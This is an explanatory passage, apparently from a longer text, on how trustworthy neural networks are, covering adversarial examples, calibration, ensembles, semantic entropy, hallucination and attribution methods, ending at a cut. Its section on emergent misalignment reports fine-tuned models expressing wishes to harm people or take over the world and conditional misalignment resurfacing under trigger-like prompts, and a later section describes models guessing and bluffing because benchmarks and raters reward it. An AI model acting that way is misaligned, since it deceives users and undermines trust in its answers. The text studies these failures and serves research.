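Goodfellow and colleagues used what they called the fast gradient sign method to find a bad direction for a whole network. A program calculates, for each input, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. It then shifts every input by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the loss. This resembles a step of gradient descent in reverse, except that it changes the inputs instead of the weights.

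"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports tests of a method for altering images so that a network misreads them. A network that normally misread about 1% of handwritten digits misread 89.4% after the method shifted each pixel by a quarter of its range, although people could still read the digits easily. The network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. Training a network on altered digits as well as ordinary ones reduced the error rate on altered digits to 17.9%, but its average confidence when wrong was still 81.4%.

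These error rates are old and don't measure how often a current system can be fooled. The arithmetic still holds for any weighted sum with many inputs, but it is less clear how much of the weakness of deep networks it explains. A network built from ReLUs is exactly linear only as long as no neuron switches on or off, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured how far this holds between an ordinary image and its adversarial version. The two images lay in different linear regions, and the networks switched regions more often along the adversarial direction than along a random one. This is evidence against a network being exactly linear between the two images, but it could still be roughly linear, because many slight bends can add up to something close to a straight line. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that linearity is enough to make a model vulnerable, but not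 that it is the main cause in every network.

Words can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixel values can, so attacks on language models usually search for wordings that produce an unwanted answer. A tester who averages results over typical prompts learns little about the worst prompt that a determined person could find. For images, some defences come with a proof that covers the worst case, but only for small changes up to a stated size.

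### Training that changes unrelated behaviour

Developers often adapt a finished language model to a particular job by *fine-tuning* it, or training it further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming requests paired with insecure code. Afterwards the model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Some answers expressed a willingness to harm people or a wish to take over the world. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

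*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original study found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions and 6% of the time on 48 others. The original researchers picked the eight afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour, but fixed the 48 in advance, so 6% is the fairer figure. At that rate, a tester who asked each question once could easily have missed the problem, and one who tested only the model's programming would have had no reason to look for it.

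Researchers at OpenAI soon reproduced the effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that training a model on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects also caused it, while training on good advice about the same subjects did not. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice gave suggestions that included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurdly wrong advice. The effect also appeared when the researchers let the model produce its own answers and rewarded the incorrect ones, instead of giving it bad answers to copy.

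Wang and colleagues call the effect surprising because people would describe the training task as "producing insecure code" and the result as "being generally evil". Researchers have explained part of the effect by looking inside the models, but only after seeing the behaviour.

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI systems can predict from training data how a model's behaviour will change. They wrote more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a certain model on a certain dataset would noticeably increase a certain kind of misbehaviour, such as deception or flattery. On a set of questions where guessing would be right half the time, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Anthropic's Fable 5 51.0%.

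Chen and colleagues then built a forecaster for this purpose. An AI system read the dataset and rated how strongly and how broadly it would push a model towards misbehaviour. A simple formula combined this rating with how often that kind of misbehaviour had appeared in earlier experiments and how prone the model already was to it. The forecaster was right 69.7% of the time, so the training data contain useful clues, but a developer who relied on it would still be wrong on about three questions in ten. They also measured misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions, which are only a rough substitute for real conversations. We also cannot tell from their results how well human experts would have done.

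Later studies differ on how common emergent misalignment is. Schreiber and Goldstein confirmed it in GPT-4o and then tried to produce it in 12 open-weight models. Because any fine-tuning can make a model behave somewhat worse, they compared each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code. They did this twice, with different random seeds. Only two of the 12 models became clearly more misaligned in both runs, and three more did in only one, so here too the seed could determine whether a fault appeared.

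The two consistent cases were very large models, with 235 billion and 671 billion weights. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also found that alignment fell after training on insecure code in all four models it tested, two from OpenAI and two large ones from the Qwen family. The subject of the training data also matters. When Schreiber and Goldstein replaced the insecure code with reckless medical advice, all 12 models they trained became misaligned. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers to 27% to 35% of unrelated prompts after fine-tuning on medical, financial or sports data. The training examples may not need to be harmful. *Position* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on unusual aesthetic or scatological tastes, which then gave misaligned answers about 5% of the time.

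Schreiber and Goldstein found that developers can sometimes avoid the problem by stopping training early. Models trained on insecure code had usually learned most of the task before they became misaligned, and in five of seven cases an earlier version had at least 90% of the skill and no significant misalignment. But their conclusion that emergent misalignment is preventable is too strong, because stopping early never worked at that level of skill for models trained on medical advice. Developers also have to measure the right thing to know when to stop. Of 15 cases in which truthfulness or general alignment got worse, only five showed both, so a developer who tracked one of them could easily miss a decline in the other.

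A model may also appear repaired when it is not. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples were enough to remove the misalignment that their tests could detect. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a similar attempt with up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. The models then gave almost no misaligned answers on the standard questions. But when the researchers added instructions that resembled the original coding data, the models occasionally gave misaligned answers again.

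In all this work, someone found the failure first and then looked for its cause. Investigators likewise had to reconstruct the causes of the 2026 incidents with AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision).

### Trusting a record without understanding it

Creel finds it unsatisfying to judge opaque systems only by their results. But in 2021 Durán and Jongsma defended *computational reliabilism*, the view that researchers may believe an AI system's results if the algorithm gives trustworthy results most of the time. People already trust many instruments on this basis, and a doctor may reasonably prescribe a drug that has done well in trials before anyone knows how it works. Even a convincing explanation of how a system works may be wrong.

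Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, apply a version of this view to astronomy. The Event Horizon Telescope, a group of radio telescopes around the world, produced the first image of a black hole's shadow in 2019 from observations made in 2017. It collects data faster than astronomers can analyse them, and neural networks could help. But the data are sparse, and many very different images would fit them equally well. Doboszewski and Elder would trust a network here only where other methods can independently check its results, in which case astronomers have little need to know how the network works.

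*Of opaque oracles* similarly argues that scientists may rely on AlphaFold2, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, if trustworthy researchers have tested it properly and shown that it is reliable in the setting where the scientists want to use it.

Duede argues that a network's opacity does no harm when scientists use its output as a hint and justify their conclusions in some other way, without relying on the network's record. In one of his examples, mathematicians wanted to know whether the geometric properties of knots were connected to an algebraic property called the signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry, and it was right about 78% of the time, far more often than chance would explain. They then worked out which geometric properties mattered most to its predictions and formed a conjecture. The first version was false, but they corrected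 it and proved the new version. The proof does not depend on the network, so it would hold even if the network had been right for the wrong reasons.

Most users, such as hospitals that screen x-rays with a network, want to act on the output but usually have no quick way to prove it correct. Duede thinks that past success usually falls short of the justification most sciences require. An obvious objection to reliabilism is that a track record covers only conditions like those in which it was collected. The pneumonia network, for example, had an excellent record at two hospital systems and did much worse at a third.

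Reliabilists can accept this. Doboszewski and Elder write of reliability under a specified range of conditions, and *Of opaque oracles* discusses reliability in a given context. On this view, the pneumonia network was reliable where its developers had tested it, and the mistake would be to use it elsewhere. The remaining dispute is whether people can specify the right range of conditions without understanding the network. Before Zech and colleagues' study, a careful developer might have listed the type of x-ray machine and the patients' ages, but probably not how much more common pneumonia was at one training hospital than at the other, because that matters only if the network is using the hospital as a clue.

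Understanding the network's internals would have helped, but Zech and colleagues discovered the problem without it, by changing the mix of patients and seeing how the score changed. Experiments like this can add to a network's test record and show where its good results stop, provided that someone suspects the right cause. So the reliabilist seems right that trust does not always require understanding. A good record is enough when the conditions of use stay close to those of the tests, or when someone can check each result independently. If a network will meet new conditions without such checks, its record does not show whether differences that nobody thought to test will make it fail.

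## How networks report their own uncertainty, and when the reports are wrong

Someone acting on a single answer from a network wants to know how likely it is to be wrong. If the network's confidence score fell whenever an input was unfamiliar, a hospital could pass unfamiliar x-rays to a doctor, even if no tester had foreseen what would make them unfamiliar. Developers have several ways to produce and correct such scores. Most work fairly well on inputs like the training data, but less well on unfamiliar inputs, where a warning would be most useful.

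### Softmax and calibration

A classifier is a network that sorts inputs into classes. It first calculates a score for each class, called a *logit*, which can be any positive or negative number. The *softmax* function then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1. It raises e, about 2.718, to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total:

confidence in class k = e^(logit of k) ÷ (sum of e^(logit) over all classes)

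Suppose a network gives a picture the logits 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for rabbit. Softmax raises e to the power of each logit, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, then divides each result by their sum, 11.11, to get 67%, 24% and 9%. The network labels the picture a cat with 67% confidence.

Nothing in this arithmetic ensures that the network is right about 67% of the time when its confidence is 67%. Agreement of that kind is *calibration*. A perfectly calibrated network would be right on a fraction p of the answers it gives with confidence p, for every p from 0 to 1. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measured how far real networks fall short with the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. The tester sorts answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to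 bins with more answers. Here is an invented example with 100 answers:

| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 70% | 20 | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| 70% to 90% | 30 | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| Over 90% | 50 | 96% | 84% | 12 points |

ECE = 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 12 = 9 points

This network is overconfident, especially when its confidence is close to 100%. For uses where mistakes could do serious harm, Guo and colleagues suggest looking at the largest gap between confidence and accuracy, here 12 points, instead of the average gap.

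A network can have a low ECE without being useful. If 5% of patients have pneumonia, a program that answers "no pneumonia" for everyone with 95% confidence has an ECE of zero and never finds a case. ECE can also understate calibration errors, because overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin cancel out.

### Temperature scaling

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class tasks. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that this was no longer true. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, an old five-layer design had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.85%, while a more accurate 110-layer ResNet had an ECE of 16.53%. On most of the image and text datasets they tested, the ECE was between 4% and 10%.

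Guo and colleagues' explanation for poor calibration starts with the loss. Developers usually train classifiers to minimise the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower this loss by becoming more confident about them. In one training run, the loss on test data got worse for a long stretch even as the share of wrong answers fell from 29% to 27%, because the network was getting worse at estimating its chance of being right. Larger networks were also less well calibrated, although Guo and colleagues don't claim to have shown that size was the cause.

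Of the corrections tested, a very simple one called *temperature scaling* worked best overall. It divides every logit by the same number T before applying softmax. With T = 2, the logits for cat, dog and rabbit become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence in "cat" falls from 67% to 51%. The classes stay in the same order, so the network's labels don't change. Developers choose the T that gives the lowest loss on examples kept out of training. On the 110-layer ResNet, this reduced the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. A more flexible correction, with thousands of adjustable numbers, fitted the held-out examples too closely and increased the ECE to 25.49%.

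That a single number worked so well suggests these networks were overconfident in a fairly uniform way. But developers choose T using examples from the same source as the test data, so it may be wrong for data from any other source. Conformal prediction, which turns scores into sets of possible answers with a guaranteed error rate, relies on a similar assumption about where the data come from.

Some later designs did not follow the trend that Guo and colleagues described. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that the newest image classifiers of its time were among the best calibrated, particularly those that did not use convolutions, the sliding filters that ResNets rely on. Differences in size and amount of training data did not fully explain this. Accuracy and calibration can therefore improve together, and a developer has to measure each new model's calibration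 instead of inferring it from accuracy or age.

### Near-certainty far from the data

Suppose a classifier has one input, x, and two classes, and the first class's logit exceeds the second's by 0.5x. With two classes, softmax depends only on this difference, so the confidence in the first class is 1/(1 + e^(−0.5x)). This is 0.73 at x = 2 and 0.99995 at x = 20. If every training example lay between −4 and 4, the training data provided no evidence about x = 20, yet the network's confidence there is far higher than anywhere in that range.

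Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that nearly every classifier built from ReLUs becomes extremely confident when almost any input is multiplied by a large enough number. The points where a neuron switches on or off divide the space of inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and the network is exactly linear inside each one. Multiplying an input by larger and larger numbers moves it away from zero in a straight line. A straight line can't re-enter a region it has left, and there are only finitely many regions, so the input eventually enters one that it never leaves. In that region, every logit changes at a constant rate. The logit with the highest rate pulls ahead of the others without limit, and softmax turns its growing lead into a confidence that approaches 100%.

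The theorem requires that no two classes have exactly the same rates of change in that final region. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak, and ordinary training seems unlikely to violate it.

Temperature scaling lowers the confidence at a given x, but the confidence still approaches 1 as x grows. With T = 5, it falls to 0.88 at x = 20, but at x = 100 it is 0.99995 again. Refusing to answer when confidence is low doesn't screen out these distant inputs either, because the network is highly confident on them.

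Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by larger and larger numbers until a network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median multiplier needed was 1.5 for a network that reads handwritten digits, and 8.1 for one that sorts photographs of animals and vehicles from the CIFAR-10 collection. Most of the multiplied images were no longer valid, because a pixel can't be brighter than the maximum. The theorem therefore doesn't directly apply to images, or to language models, whose inputs come from a fixed vocabulary. It does apply to measurements with no natural upper limit. For example, a patient's weight will be 1,000 times too large if a hospital clerk enters it in grams when the network expects kilograms.

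Networks can also be overconfident about valid images that belong to none of their classes. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence was 95% on its own test images and 80% on photographs of house numbers. Hein and colleagues then trained another copy to give low confidence on noise, including noise that a program had altered to raise the confidence as far as possible. This copy's average confidence on house numbers was 26%, and it lost no accuracy on its own test images. But its average confidence on ordinary photographs of other kinds of objects stayed at 76%. Training on noise helped least with images that resembled the training data, which a network in use will probably receive most often.

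Some classifiers become less certain far from their training data. Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, whose neurons respond to how close an input is to stored training examples. Far from all the examples, every neuron's output approaches zero, so the logits become equal and the confidence is spread evenly over the classes. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) gets a related guarantee for ReLU networks by adding an extra class whose logit exceeds the original ones far from the data. In the one-dimensional example, suppose the two original logits are 0.5x and 0, and the extra class has a logit of 0.05x² − 3. At x = 2 the extra class has little effect, and the confidence in the first class is still 72%. At x = 20 the extra class receives 99.9%. This prevents extreme confidence in the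 original classes very far from the training data, but an unfamiliar photograph may not be far away in this sense.

### Asking several networks

A single network's confidence reflects one set of weights, but many sets may fit the training data equally well. Suppose a developer trains five copies of the absolute-value network only on positive numbers, with the weight b starting at 0.3, 0.9, −0.4, 1.2 and 0.1. All five return 2 for an input of 2, but for −2 they return 0.6, 1.8, −0.8, 2.4 and 0.2. No single copy reveals a problem, but their disagreement shows that the training data did not determine the answer for −2.

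*Bayesian neural networks* extend this idea to every possible set of weights. The developer starts with a probability for each set of weights before training, and raises or lowers it according to how well that set fits the data. The prediction is then an average over all of them:

probability of answer y = sum over all weights w of (probability of y given w) × (probability of w given the data)

In the absolute-value example, positive training numbers narrow down the weight a but leave b as uncertain as before. The predictions for negative inputs therefore stay spread out, as they should. For a network with millions of weights, nobody can calculate this sum exactly, so researchers use approximations.

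One approximation that takes relatively little computation uses dropout, a training technique that switches off a random selection of neurons at each step. Developers normally stop using dropout after training, but in 2016 Gal and Ghahramani proposed *Monte Carlo dropout*, which keeps it on when the network is in use. The developer runs the same input through the network perhaps 30 times, with different neurons off each time, and looks at how much the outputs vary. This requires only one trained network, but the variants share all their weights and may differ less than separately trained networks would.

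A *deep ensemble*, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed in the same year, is closer to the five copies above. The developer trains several networks on the same task from different random starting weights and averages their probabilities. Five networks take five times as much computation to train and run as one. An ensemble also includes only a handful of the sets of weights that would fit the data, and these may not be representative.

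### Separating noise from ignorance

When an ensemble's averaged prediction is close to fifty-fifty, a user may want to know whether the input is ambiguous or the members lack knowledge about it. A common method separates these with *entropy*, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. The entropy is minus the sum of p × log₂ p over the possible answers. It is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. The split works as follows:

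- total uncertainty is the entropy of the members' averaged prediction;
- aleatoric uncertainty is the average of the members' own entropies;
- epistemic uncertainty is the total minus the aleatoric part.

Suppose one member of an ensemble gives a 90% chance of pneumonia and another gives 10%. Their average is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each member's own entropy is −0.9 × log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 × log₂ 0.1, or 0.47 bits. The remaining 0.53 bits come from their disagreement and count as epistemic uncertainty.

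| Members' probabilities | Average | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.00 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit | 0 bits |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits | 0 bits |

The averaged prediction is 50% in both of the top two rows, so a user who saw only the average could not tell them apart. In the first row, more training data of the same kind should bring the members' predictions closer together. In the second, both members predict 50%, and settling the question may take a different kind of measurement.

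These labels are reliable only if the members disagree when they lack relevant knowledge. A network that has learned to spread its confidence evenly across classes for unfamiliar images, like the one that Hein and colleagues trained on noise, gives each of two classes 50%. An ensemble of such networks would report all of this uncertainty as aleatoric, although it comes from a lack of relevant knowledge. The last row of the table also looks the same whether both members are right or both are wrong.

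### Confidence after a distribution shift

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared these methods on classification problems while shifting the inputs progressively further from the training data. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the shift grew, whatever the method, and good calibration on ordinary test data did not usually carry over to shifted data. Temperature scaling, for example, did well on ordinary test data but poorly on heavily shifted data, as one would expect, since developers tune it on familiar examples. Deep ensembles held up best on most measures, and about five members seemed to be enough.

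The image classifiers in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* lost less calibration under shift than earlier generations had, so the exact figures from 2019 don't describe newer designs. But they still lost some, and a developer still cannot infer a network's calibration on new data from its calibration on old data. D'Amour and colleagues' networks for diabetic eye disease had the same problem with images from an unfamiliar type of camera.

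Ensembles miss an error when all their members make it, and this can happen often. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50. Two copies gave the same label to 49% of the ObjectNet photographs, but an average copy was right about only 26% of the photographs. Even if the two copies were right about exactly the same ones, they must have agreed on a wrong label for at least 23% of the collection, which is almost half of the photographs they agreed on. A larger ensemble would catch some of these shared mistakes, and so would checking the confidence behind each label. Disagreement between two copies was still informative, because it was three times as common on ObjectNet as on ordinary images.

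Members of an ensemble make some of the same mistakes partly because they share training data. If a developer trained an ensemble on the pooled x-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH, recognising which hospital an x-ray came from would lower the loss for every member. All of them could learn this shortcut and then agree on the same wrong answers for x-rays from Indiana.

A shared training method can have the same effect. Many developers use *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. In the absolute-value network, positive examples hold the weight a close to 1 but never affect b, so weight decay shrinks b towards zero wherever it started. All five copies then wrongly return 0 for an input of −2, and they no longer give the different answers that warned they were unreliable. Guo and colleagues found that weight decay improved calibration on ordinary test data, so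 a developer could have good reason to use it and lose this warning by doing so.

### What a language model's probabilities measure

A language model works as a classifier with very many classes. At each step it applies softmax to the logits of all the *tokens* (words or parts of words) that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole answer. If a model gives "15" a probability of 0.5 as the start of a date, and then gives "June" a probability of 0.4, the probability of "15 June" is 0.2.

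This number measures how likely the model is to produce those words. On a multiple-choice question, where the answer is a single letter, it can serve as the model's confidence that the answer is right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on such questions. The model was well calibrated after its initial training on text, and less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward preferred answers.

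Token probabilities are a looser guide to a model's uncertainty when it can phrase its answer freely. A model may put nearly all its probability on answers that name George Eliot as the author of *Middlemarch*, but divide it between "George Eliot", "It was George Eliot" and many other wordings, so each wording has a low probability. Outsiders often can't get a commercial model's probabilities at all. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a workaround that runs the finished answer through a second, open model and uses that model's token probabilities. This measures the second model's uncertainty about the text, which may differ from the first's if the two models have different knowledge or styles.

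Users mostly see only the wording of an answer. A model could signal doubt with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", and *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) measured how well such unprompted hedges distinguish wrong answers from right ones. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong more often, at 64.0%, but 40.2% of the answers without a hedge were wrong too. These figures imply an overall error rate of about 44%, so a reader who discarded every hedged answer would have reduced it by only about four points. The degree of hedging ranked answers only slightly better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.56 compared with 0.5.

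The models did no better with questions that left out something essential, such as which person or place the question was about. They could answer these only by assuming the missing information, and 52.0% of the answers were wrong. The models stated their assumption or mentioned that information was missing in only 27 of the 471 answers. That number is very low, although the researchers did not plan this comparison in advance and their phrase search could have missed some unusual wordings.

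Developers may be able to learn more about a model's uncertainty than they can from its unprompted hedges. Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that asking a language model about its own answers, or analysing its internal activity, helped predict whether the answers were right. These methods are also imperfect. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes a systematic tendency for models to overestimate their chance of being correct.

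### Semantic entropy

*Semantic entropy*, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids the problem of multiple wordings by measuring how much a model's answers differ in meaning. *HalluScan* (2026) gives the steps. A program asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. A second model then checks pairs of answers for entailment, meaning that one answer must be true if the other is. Two answers go into the same group if each entails the other. Finally, the program calculates the entropy of the groups:

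semantic entropy = −(sum over groups of p × log p), where p is the share of answers in the group

Suppose a model answers the question about *Middlemarch* ten times, with "George Eliot" five times, "It was George Eliot" three times and "Mary Ann Evans", the novelist's real name, twice. The entropy by wording is 1.49 bits. If the second model groups all ten answers together because they name the same person, the semantic entropy is zero. Now suppose the model gives an obscure composer's birthday as 3 March four times, 15 June three times and 1 January three times. The entropy by wording and the semantic entropy are both 1.57 bits. Entropy by wording is almost the same for the two questions, so only semantic entropy separates the one the model can answer from the one it can't.

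In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and tasks. It predicted wrong answers with an average AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy that ignores meaning. *Wrong with Confidence* used different questions and models, so its figure of 0.56 is not strictly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the variation in a model's repeated answers contains information that its phrasing does not convey.

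The method requires a lot of computation. Generating ten answers takes ten times as much as generating one, and sorting them can take up to 90 entailment checks. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses Bayesian statistics to estimate the same quantity with less computation. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) estimates it from the model's internal activity, without sampling. Other researchers have looked inside models for the circuits that lead to "I don't know".

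None of these versions can detect an error that the model makes consistently. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) points out that semantic entropy depends only on the model's own distribution of answers. If the model has learned a false claim from its training text and repeats it ten times, the entropy is zero. Kalai and colleagues came close to this case when they asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". It answered "2" or "3" every time, although the word has only one. Two groups of answers can't have an entropy above 1 bit, so a detector would rate these ten wrong answers as more certain than the invented birthdays above. Ensembles have the same problem when their members share an error, but it is probably worse here because all the answers come from the same weights.

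### Grading that rewards guessing

Researchers call a plausible but false statement by a language model a *hallucination*. Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They explain hallucinations partly by the initial training on text and partly by how developers later train and test the model.

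During its initial training, a model learns to imitate the distribution of its training text. Kalai and colleagues compare generating true statements with an easier task, in which the model only has to classify statements as valid or not. The statements are half true ones and half random errors. They prove that, when there are many more ways to be wrong than right and the model is roughly calibrated,

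rate of false statements ≳ 2 × rate of mistakes in classification

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has never seen a person's birthday can only guess whether a date is correct. It misclassifies about half the statements, and the bound then implies that its rate of false statements is close to 100%. How often this happens depends on the share of birthdays missing from the training text, which a statistical method due to Alan Turing estimates from the share of facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a model that has just finished this stage should give false answers to at least about 20% of birthday questions.

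Good calibration does not prevent these falsehoods. A model that gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365 is perfectly calibrated about an unknown birthday, but any date it picks will almost certainly be wrong. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a model can avoid such errors only by departing from calibration as their theorem defines it. A simple program can do this and never hallucinate if it answers only from a fixed list or a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". Their result applies to models that imitate text, and they reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable for every language model.

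Later training could therefore teach models to say "I don't know" instead of guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this by giving one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 of 100 questions and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the others. One model leaves those 40 blank and scores 60. The other guesses and scores about 70, but makes about 30 false statements. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but could still score it below a fair answer that contained a hallucination.

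They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A guess with probability p of being right is then worth p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points on average, which is positive only if p is greater than t. For a threshold of 75%, the formula gives a penalty of 3 points, although their text gives 2. With a 3-point penalty, the honest model in the example still scores 60, while the guessing model gains 10 points from its correct guesses, loses 90 for its wrong ones and ends with −20.

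The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge objected in *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the idea was not new. Kalai and colleagues partly agree, since other researchers had already proposed penalties for wrong answers, mostly in special tests for hallucination. Kalai and colleagues add the demand that the most influential general benchmarks adopt these penalties and state the threshold openly, because a few special tests can't outweigh many others that reward guessing.

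A more serious difficulty is that the argument proves only what a test-taker should do to maximise its score, not that real models hallucinate because developers optimise them for such tests. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a post about the same research, says that evaluations encourage guessing but do not directly cause hallucinations. Training experiments provide better evidence. In 2025 Damani and colleagues rewarded models both for correct answers and for stating a confidence that matched their success. This improved calibration with no loss of accuracy, whereas rewarding only correct answers made calibration worse. These results support the view that incentives matter, but they don't show how much of the hallucination in commercial models incentives explain.

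Human raters can also give models an incentive to bluff. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* accepts the argument about benchmarks and adds that raters often prefer fluent, confident answers to hedged ones. Developers use such ratings to train reward models, which then score a language model's answers during reinforcement learning. If raters do have this preference, new rules for benchmarks would remove only part of the incentive to bluff.

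Some errors have causes other than guessing. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the letters in its maker's name, while DeepSeek-R1, a related model that works through problems step by step, spelled the name out and counted correctly. Kalai and colleagues attribute the difference to the quality of the model. A penalty for wrong answers would not have helped DeepSeek-V3 unless it could also detect that its count was doubtful.

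The same limit applies to confidence thresholds in general. A model that is right only 60% of the time when its internal estimate is 90% will answer questions that it should leave blank, whatever the penalty. But a stated threshold lets a tester measure the problem without asking the model for a probability or looking inside it. The tester can tell the model to answer only when it is more than 90% confident, then count how many of its answers are wrong. If more than one in ten are, the model is overconfident on that kind of question.

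## Explaining individual outputs

A confidence score helps a doctor decide which x-rays to check, but it doesn't show what the network's answers depended on. The pneumonia network that used the hospital as a clue could have given the same answer, with the same confidence, based on something in the lungs. Researchers have developed many methods that explain one output at a time without decoding the whole network. If these explanations were reliable, a developer could use them to find a shortcut before it caused mistakes at a new hospital.

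### Gradients, local models and Shapley values

The simplest explanation is the *gradient*. For each input, it gives the rate at which the output would change if that input rose slightly. An image has one such number per pixel, and a picture of these numbers is called a *saliency map*. Because a gradient describes only very small changes, some methods combine several gradients. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of noisy copies of the image, while integrated gradients adds up the gradients of images along a path from a *baseline*, such as an all-black image, to the real one.

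LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, fits a simple model around one input. It makes many altered copies of the input, runs the network on each, and finds the weighted sum that best matches the results, with the closest copies counting most. The weights are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show that an image network was identifying wolves by the snow in the background.

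SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, uses a rule that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of a joint effort. A program sets all the inputs to baseline values, then switches them to their real values one at a time and records how much each switch changes the output. The *Shapley value* of an input is the average change it causes over every possible order.

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with the formula x + xy, where x is income in some unit and y is years in the current job. An applicant with x = 2 and y = 3 scores 8, and a baseline with both inputs at zero scores 0. If income switches from the baseline to the applicant's value first, the score rises from 0 to 2, and job years then raise it from 2 to 8. If job years switch first, the score stays at 0 because there is no income to multiply, and income then raises it to 8. Income is therefore credited with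 the average of 2 and 8, which is 5, and job years with the average of 6 and 0, which is 3.

Suppose the baseline is instead an applicant with an income of 1 and four years in the job, who scores 5. Changing income first adds 5 to the score, and then changing job years from four to three subtracts 2. If job years change first, that subtracts 1, and changing income then adds 4.

| Baseline (income, job years) | Baseline score | Income | Job years | Sum |
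|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| 1, 4 | 5 | 4.5 | −1.5 | 3 |
| 2, 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The formula and the applicant are the same in every row, but the value for job years is positive in the first row and negative in the second. Income has a value of zero in the third row, although doubling it would double the score. Each row correctly compares the applicant with a different baseline. An applicant is likely to ask whether another year in the job would help. It would add 2 points to the score, but none of the rows shows this directly.

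Lundberg and Lee proved that, for explanations that add up in this way, only Shapley values satisfy three reasonable conditions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proof assumes the program already has a way to fill in the missing inputs, and this choice can change the answer. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, describe two common alternatives to a single baseline. The program can average over values from the whole population, or only over people who resemble the applicant in the inputs already switched. The second method accounts for correlations in the data, but it can credit an input that the model ignores. For example, if the score depended only on income, and income always rose with education, each would get half the credit.

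Correlated inputs also make explanations unstable. When two inputs carry nearly the same information, one copy of a network may rely on the first and a retrained copy on the second, with equal accuracy. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint by independent researchers, argues that no ranking of such inputs can be faithful to each copy, stable across retraining and complete. A computer has checked the core argument. The argument allows a ranking to be right about the copy it describes, but a bank that retrains its model may have to give the same applicant a different reason for its decision.

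### Maps that ignore the network

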